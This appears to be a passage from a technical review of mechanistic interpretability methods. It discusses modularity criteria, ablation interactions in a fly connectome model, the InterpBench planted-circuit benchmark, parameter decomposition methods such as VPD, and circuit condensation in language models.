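The argument also leads to a rule for adding up links. Suppose a researcher is willing to ignore an average squared change in the output of up to $\varepsilon$. If a variable in one module affects another module through a link of strength $w$, changing the variable by $\delta$ changes the output by roughly $w\delta$. The change is negligible as long as $\delta$ is below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/w$. A weak link therefore leaves the first module more freedom than a strong one, and the rule measures that freedom in orders of magnitude. The total interaction across a boundary is

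$$\sum_i \log_{10} \frac{w_i}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

and any link weaker than the cut-off $c$ counts as zero. The best division makes this total as small as possible.

With a cut-off of 0.01, a link of strength 0.1 counts as $\log_{10}(0.1/0.01) = 1$, and a link of strength 1 counts as $\log_{10}(1/0.01) = 2$. Two links of 0.1 therefore count as much as one link of 1. Simply adding the strengths would give 0.2 and 1, so that method would always cut the two weak links. Under the logarithmic rule, the choice depends on the cut-off:

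| Cut-off $c$ | Two links of 0.1 | One link of 1 | Where to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | Across the two weak links |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.30 | Across the two weak links |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.001 | 4 | 3 | Across the strong link |

The paper calls the rule a rough starting guess because the rule treats each link as an independent constraint on the first module. If two links carry the same information, the rule counts one constraint twice.

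They also regard the choice of cut-off as an open problem. One suggestion is to train several models on the same task with different random seeds and set the loss cut-off $\varepsilon$ near the variation between them. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) make a related proposal based on renormalisation, a family of methods that physicists use to remove fine detail from a theory while preserving its large-scale predictions. They distinguish the cut-off that an analyst imposes from the finest detail that the network has learned, and argue that the analyst's cut-off should be consistent with the network's. Possible signs of the network's cut-off include directions in activation space along which activations hardly vary. They don't expect every network to have one correct scale. On this view, a result's dependence on the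 cut-off is a problem only if the analyst chooses the cut-off without evidence from the network.

### From toy models to language models

The Local Interaction Basis is a variant that measures effects on the next layer instead of on the final output. In a linear network, it ensures that each variable affects at most one variable in the next layer. Real networks are nonlinear, so researchers have to test whether it helps with them.

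Bushnaq and colleagues tested the approach in a 2024 follow-up. According to the summary in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the new variables were interpretable, modular and sparsely connected in toy models, but much less useful in language models. This is a serious setback, because the logarithmic rule can find good modules only if it starts from variables that are good units.

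One possible reason is that the basis has at most as many variables as the layer has neurons. If a language model represents more features than that, as researchers who train large sparse autoencoders assume, some variables must mix several features. The original paper mentions a basis with more directions than neurons as a possible improvement.

### Interactions measured by removing pairs

Researchers can measure pairwise ablation interactions without choosing a basis within each unit, because they remove whole units. Mahdavi and colleagues measured these interactions in a published simulation of how a fly walks. The simulation is based on a connectome, a map of the fly's neurons and their connections. It contains 4,604 neurons, including 144 motor neurons. An earlier study had found that the walking rhythm survives with only the motor neurons, one stimulated neuron and three interneurons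 (numbered 277, 617 and 1167). Mahdavi and colleagues defined damage as the average drop in a score for how rhythmically the motor neurons fire.

Neurons 277 and 617 had an interaction score of −0.89 because removing either one was enough to eliminate the rhythm. The remaining pairs scored between −0.06 and −0.10. The score was exactly 0.000 for 24 random pairs elsewhere in the network because removing those neurons had no effect.

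The weak scores are puzzling, because neuron 1167 is just as necessary to the reduced circuit as the other two. That circuit has a damage of 0.017, and deleting any one or any two of the three interneurons raises it to 0.912. Every pair should therefore have an interaction of

$$0.017 + 0.912 - 0.912 - 0.912 = -0.895.$$

Mahdavi and colleagues probably measured the interactions with the rest of the network in place, where a fourth interneuron, number 86, can substitute for 1167. Replacing 1167 with 86 in the reduced circuit leaves damage of only 0.078. If removing 1167 from the full network does about the same damage, its interaction with either of the other two is about −0.08, which fits the reported range. The score for a pair therefore depends on which other neurons are present, as it did for $a_1$ and $r$ in the five-unit network.

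Mahdavi and colleagues corrected a sign error in an earlier version of their code, and they ask for an independent check before anyone relies on the exact sizes of the values.

They also compared real wiring with rewired versions, much as Filan and colleagues had compared trained networks with shuffled ones. In a model of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with 176,422 neurons, the average positive interaction over 80 pairs was about $10^{-8}$ with the real wiring and about $10^{-14}$ with the rewired version. Both values are negligible next to damages of 0.1 to 0.5. In a smaller model of the nerve cord, in which every connection was excitatory, the rewired version scored higher than the real one.

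These averages may reflect the sampling more than the wiring. The walking simulation has 4,459 neurons that a researcher can remove without deleting the input or the output, and they form about 9.9 million pairs. Only three of these pairs consist of two necessary interneurons. A random sample will almost certainly miss them, so finding the relevant neurons first and then measuring how they interact is more efficient.

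The number of pairs to test grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and testing them all is manageable. A dictionary of 30,000 features would make about 450 million. *Conditional Co-Ablation* focused on one group of heads and their backups. Even testing every pair would miss interactions among three components.

### A stream that connects everything

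The residual stream creates 9,504 possible links between heads in different layers of GPT-2 small, even if researchers treat it as a channel rather than a unit.

Defenders of the interaction criterion can reply that most of these links may be weak. Some evidence for this comes from image classifiers. ResNet layers also add their outputs to a running sum, yet the three ResNets that Filan and colleagues examined were more clusterable than shuffled versions of the same networks. When Hod and colleagues removed clusters from ResNet18, unusually many were important, although the typical cluster was not.

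The reply works less well with the logarithmic rule, because many weak links can outweigh a few strong ones. With a cut-off of 0.01, 100 links of strength 0.02 add up to 30, the same as 15 links of strength 1. Raising the cut-off to 0.02 reduces the weak links' total to zero. If a transformer's heads all affect one another slightly, a small change in the cut-off could therefore determine whether it looks like a single block or many separate modules.

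### Links on inputs that never occur

Clustering by weights requires no data, so it takes little compute, but it counts links that the network never uses, such as a large weight from a neuron that is off for every real input.

The Interaction Basis avoids the problem by dropping directions that are always zero on the training data. However, a dropped direction could matter on an unfamiliar input. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* argues in response that developers often train networks with weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that do not help. A weight that reads a direction absent from the training data should shrink towards zero, so the trained network would ignore that direction if it appeared.

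The argument from weight decay is a good one for directions that never vary in training, but it does not cover neurons that happened to activate together throughout training. Those neurons' weights are useful, so weight decay would not remove them, and a new input could still activate one neuron without the other.

It also doesn't cover rare inputs. Suppose a direction has the value 1 on one training input in a million and 0 on all the others, so its root-mean-square size is 0.001. With a cut-off of 0.01 for both activations and links, the method would treat the direction as noise, even if it completely changed the output on those rare inputs. A researcher can prevent this by adding more inputs of the same kind to the data, but only if they already know which behaviour to look for.

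## Tests on networks whose parts are known

Nobody knows the true components of GPT-2 small, so researchers can only compare a proposed circuit with the model's behaviour or with another proposed circuit. They can score a method against a known correct answer only if they test it on a network whose parts they specified beforehand.

### Planted circuits

Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a program written in a language called RASP into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. Tracr compiled the tiny network that calculates the proportion of "x" characters. Three search methods recovered that network's corrected circuit perfectly.

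Compiled networks may make a search method look better than it is. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero, and that their features never share dimensions. The search only has to separate parts that do something from parts that do nothing, whereas in an ordinary language model it has to separate the parts that matter for one behaviour from parts that do other things.

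Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to contain known circuits. Their benchmark has 86 small transformers, 85 of which implement compiled programs, while the last performs a simplified version of the indirect-object task. Before training, they matched each attention head and MLP block of the compiled network to one in the new network, and left some of the new heads unmatched. Training then rewarded the new network for meeting three requirements:

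1. It gives the right output.
2. If a matched unit receives its activation from a run on another input, the output changes as the compiled network's output does under the same swap.
3. If an unmatched unit receives its activation from another input, the output stays correct.

Gupta and colleagues added the third requirement to an existing training method. Without that requirement, unmatched units often affected the output, even in networks that met the first two perfectly.

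They ran five search methods on 16 of the networks and scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random edge from the planted circuit above a random edge from outside it. ACDC and attribution patching with averaged gradients (EAP-IG) did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. ACDC also beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which units to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen probing score about 74 per cent of the time. Earlier comparisons, on a few tasks, had not found a clear difference between these two methods.

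Plain attribution patching did badly. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained each network until it met the second and third requirements on every validation example. A gradient method might therefore fail on the benchmark because of how its networks were made, which weakens their claim that a method that fails on the benchmark will also fail on the largest models.

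The answer key is also biased towards one criterion. It counts a unit as outside the circuit if swapping its activation for one from another input makes no difference, and ACDC uses the same kind of swap to decide what to remove. A high score therefore shows that ACDC is good at finding units that are relevant by this criterion, but not that the criterion is right. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead (zero ablation), some units outside the planted circuits did affect the output. They suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. A simpler explanation is that their training lets a unit outside the planted circuit supply a constant, like $k$ in the five-unit network.

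The second requirement also rules out backups. If swapping a matched unit changes the program's answer, it must change the network's answer too, so no unmatched unit can make up for the change. In GPT-2 small, backup heads were one of the main reasons ablation gave misleading results. A search method can therefore do well on this benchmark even if it can't handle backups.

### Splitting the weights into parts

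The planted circuits consist of heads and MLP blocks, so researchers cannot use them to test whether those are the right units. They use parameter decomposition to look for the units themselves, by splitting a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights.

There are many ways to do this. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged can be split as

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

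or as

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

If every input is either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, the top split needs only one of its parts at a time, because the other part outputs zero, while the bottom split needs both. If the inputs are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the reverse is true. The best parts therefore depend on the inputs as well as the weights.

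*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains that the method selects the $k$ parts that seem most important for an input, adds them together, and runs the network with only their sum as its weights. Training adjusts the parts so that this run gives the original network's output, all the parts add up to the original weights, and each part is as simple as possible. Each part is as large as the whole network, so the method needs a lot of computing resources.

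The stochastic method uses much smaller parts. Each one is a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$, which reads a single direction $v$ from the incoming vector and writes a single direction $u$. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that the stochastic method also learns how important each part is, instead of always selecting a fixed number. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* builds on it with a method called VPD, which works as follows:

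1. Write each weight matrix as $W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small.
2. Train a separate network to give each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token.
3. Multiply each part by a number between $g$ and 1. A part with importance 1 stays intact, while a part with importance 0 can be absent, fully present or anything in between. Choose some of these numbers at random, and use an optimiser to find others that damage the output as much as possible.
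4. Adjust the parts and their importances to keep the output close to the original, with a penalty on total importance and a further penalty on parts that are important for many tokens.

The third step prevents cheating with a lookup table. Someone could invent a separate part for each training input, have it reproduce the right output, and call every other part unimportant for that input. Such parts would reveal nothing about the network. They fail the third step because the parts for other inputs may also be present, and those would disrupt the output.

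The method penalizes frequent use of a part because even a rank-one part can combine unrelated mechanisms. In a theoretical example, a small network contains 64 rank-one circuits in groups of eight, and only one circuit is active at a time. The eight circuits in a group add up to another rank-one matrix, so without the penalty, nothing in the method would favor separating them.

### Relevance joined to simplicity

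Parameter decomposition uses a relevance criterion, under which a part is important for an input if removing it changes the output. It also favours simple parts, few of which are important for any one input. The method does not directly measure how strongly the parts interact, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* speculates that it favours weak interactions, because it is hard to make many parts removable in any combination if they interact strongly.

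Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue on theoretical grounds for preferring simpler explanations. They measure the length of an explanation and the length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour from it, then look for the shortest explanation that keeps the corrections below a chosen limit. They acknowledge that an explanation's length depends on who has to understand it. Even with an agreed measure of length, a short list of weights may describe a complicated computation, a problem that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges in its own method.

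The preference for simple parts does not always keep idle units out of important parts. In the five-unit network, $r$ reads $a_1+a_2$ with weight 1, and the idle unit $s$ reads the same sum with weight 10. A single rank-one part can write to both units, or one part can write to $r$ and another, which is never important, can write to $s$. Both splits add up to the original weights and need the same number of important parts on every input, so VPD's penalties do not favour the split that isolates $s$.

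*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that parameter decomposition can recover known mechanisms in toy models, including mechanisms that do not correspond to neurons, heads or layers. It also cites earlier work that found induction heads in a toy transformer. These results test the choice of units, which is assumed in tests on the InterpBench networks.

### A small language model

The largest test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model's true parts are unknown, so the evidence is indirect. The researchers allowed for 38,912 rank-one parts, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 of these mattered at any one token.

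The parts reproduce the model only roughly. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. The loss rose to 2.84 when the researchers partly removed unimportant parts at random, and to 2.99 when they multiplied every part by its importance. The original model had reached those losses after about 27 and 9 per cent of its training computation, respectively.

The optimiser could also find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal ruined the output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. The researchers want the method to be more robust than this, but not completely robust, because an optimiser can exploit accidental interference between parts that otherwise do almost nothing. They have no settled rule for how much robustness is enough.

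More encouragingly, VPD seems to avoid feature splitting, at least in this model. When the researchers gave it between half and four times as many possible parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). Transcoders, which like sparse autoencoders rely on a dictionary of features, used more features as their dictionaries grew.

The results also cast doubt on attention heads as units. Every query and key part in the model's second attention layer spanned more than one head. One query part and one key part together directed attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing their interaction destroyed that attention in all of them. A search over heads would split what the decomposition identifies as one mechanism into several components.

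### Six parts or 150

The researchers then looked for the parts that lead the model to continue "The princess lost" with "her". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They pruned the parts in two ways, with and without testing the worst combinations of removals.

| Pruning method | Parts kept | Probability of "her" with parts weighted by importance | Probability of "her" under worst-case removals |
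|---|---|---|---|
| Without worst-case tests | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| With worst-case tests | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to understand. Four parts carry the association with women from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit also works for "The lady lost". It would be an excellent explanation if judged only by faithfulness and size.

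But the other parts of the model also affect the prediction, and some combinations of them outweigh the effect of these six. The researchers conclude that the small circuit leaves out most of the relevant computation, and they suspect that many published circuits have the same problem. Even with the circuit of 150 parts, the rest of the model can still change the prediction to some extent.

The opposite worry is that 150 is too many. In a normal run, every part is fully present, so the partial removals that the optimiser finds never occur. Under Craver's Matching condition, such a test would be weak evidence about what the parts do in a normal run. The researchers use it because they want to combine explanations. If one set of parts explains one input and a second set explains another, the union should work for both inputs. This is a good reason to require some robustness, but not robustness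 against every combination an optimiser can find.

### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to single weight matrices from larger models. To test whether the parts were interpretable, they showed a language model four examples of text on which one part was active and one example from a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, VPD scored 0.20, no better than guessing, while their own method scored 0.62.

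Their method ties each weight part to a feature in the model's activations and trains the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, instead of relying on the model's final output. They applied it to one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, the method found parts for several known steps of the indirect-object circuit, including induction and name moving, without using the published circuit in training.

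The developers of a rival method made this comparison, and the odd-one-out test measures whether a part has a recognisable theme, not whether the model uses it as a unit. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because including it gave mixed or worse results. VPD relies mainly on that requirement to prevent feature splitting, so the parts Cao and colleagues found may be easier to recognise but depend more on the researcher's choices.

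### Networks trained to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a network so that its circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues train language models in which most weights are zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace. In *Seeing is Believing* (2024), Liu, Gan and Tegmark give each neuron a position in space and penalise long connections, which encourages the network to form modules. Draye and colleagues (2025) make the attention connections of an already trained model sparser and report circuits with up to 97 times fewer edges.

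Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, instead shrinks the circuit for one chosen behaviour. The method starts with an ordinary model and all its edges, and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by an attribution score.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30 per cent, so that they carry activations from an altered prompt.
3. Train a small set of added weights, about 1 to 2 per cent of the model's size, to reproduce the original model's output through the edges that remain.
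4. Keep the cut only if accuracy on the task stays within 5 percentage points and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts general text, rises by no more than 5 per cent. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviours in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unaltered model. On average it had about an eighth as many edges. The same search without training gave circuits about seven times as large as the condensed ones, so most of the reduction comes from changing the model.

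| Behaviour | Median edges in condensed circuit | Average reduction compared with EAP-IG | Edges that matter when removed alone | Exhaustively tested circuits with no removable edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | 38 | 17.7 times | 15% | 2 of 7 |
| Repeating a pattern (induction) | 98 | 18.2 times | 12% | 6 of 6 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 234 | 5.1 times | 4% | None small enough |
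| Completing Python documentation | 497 | 2.7 times | 3% | 3 of 6 |

The altered models are somewhat worse at other tasks. On WikiText-2, a standard text dataset not used in training or selection, perplexity rose by a median of 9 per cent and by about 70 per cent in the worst case. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

### Testing every subset and pair

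A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 possible subsets and 78 pairs of edges, so a computer can test them all. A circuit with 400 edges has $2^{400}$ subsets, too many to test. Senthil Kumar set the limit for exhaustive testing at 13 edges, and 19 condensed circuits were small enough. The matching circuits from unaltered models were all too large, and the smallest had 68 edges.

Eleven of the 19 circuits had no smaller subset that still performed the task. Seven of the others had one to three edges too many, and the worst had 12 edges when 3 would have been enough. The method often finds a minimal circuit, but only an exhaustive test can confirm that a circuit is minimal.

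Tests of single edges are much less informative, because a circuit can matter as a whole even when most of its edges seem dispensable. In a typical circuit with eight edges or fewer, removing any one edge lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. In larger circuits, few edges had that much effect on their own. Yet when Senthil Kumar removed the whole circuit, accuracy fell to about chance on the indirect-object task and to zero on two others, while removing the same number of random edges did little harm.

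Tests of pairs of edges on 48 runs gave further evidence that the effects of edges in a small circuit depend on each other. Every circuit contained at least one pair whose joint effect differed clearly from the sum of the two separate effects, and a typical edge had about seven such partners.

In 87 per cent of the strong cases, removing both edges together did less damage than the total from removing each one separately. Senthil Kumar explains that removing one edge can eliminate much of the model's margin for the right answer, which leaves less to lose when the other is removed. As with $r$ and $k$ in the five-unit network, such a result does not show that the edges influence each other directly.

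### From altered networks to ordinary ones

The main objection to all these tests is that building or retraining a network may remove what makes ordinary networks hard to analyze. For example, after condensation, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. It keeps all three name movers but loses three of the eight backup name movers and all the previous-token heads.

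Senthil Kumar also tested how closely each model follows the published algorithm by swapping the information that the S-inhibition heads carry. The answer changed as the algorithm predicts in 93 per cent of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5 per cent in the original model. Someone who studied only the condensed circuit would therefore overestimate how closely the original model follows the algorithm.

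However, in a typical case, all of the condensed circuit's edges were already in the larger circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model, while a random set of edges would have had an overlap of 8 per cent. The condensed circuit and the original model also chose the same answer on a median of 96.5 per cent of test prompts. This is good evidence that the condensed circuit uses connections that matter in the original, but with retrained weights it may use them differently.

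Some direct evidence suggests that results for search methods carry over to ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled networks, on their own networks and on networks trained in the ordinary way for the same tasks. Under ACDC, their own networks behaved more like the ordinary ones than the compiled networks did. They also found that averaging gradients greatly improves attribution patching. Senthil Kumar's results on eight unaltered language models agree, since plain attribution patching needed about 2.3 times as many edges as EAP-IG, which averages gradients, for similar accuracy. A benchmark of small planted circuits can therefore help researchers choose between search methods, though it provides little evidence about how those methods handle backups.

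A developer who wants to understand an ordinary model could also condense it first and then use the altered version, but this works only for behaviours the developer names in advance. After Senthil Kumar condensed a model for the indirect-object task, the circuit for that task was typically 16 times smaller than in the original model. Circuits for the other three behaviours were no easier to find.
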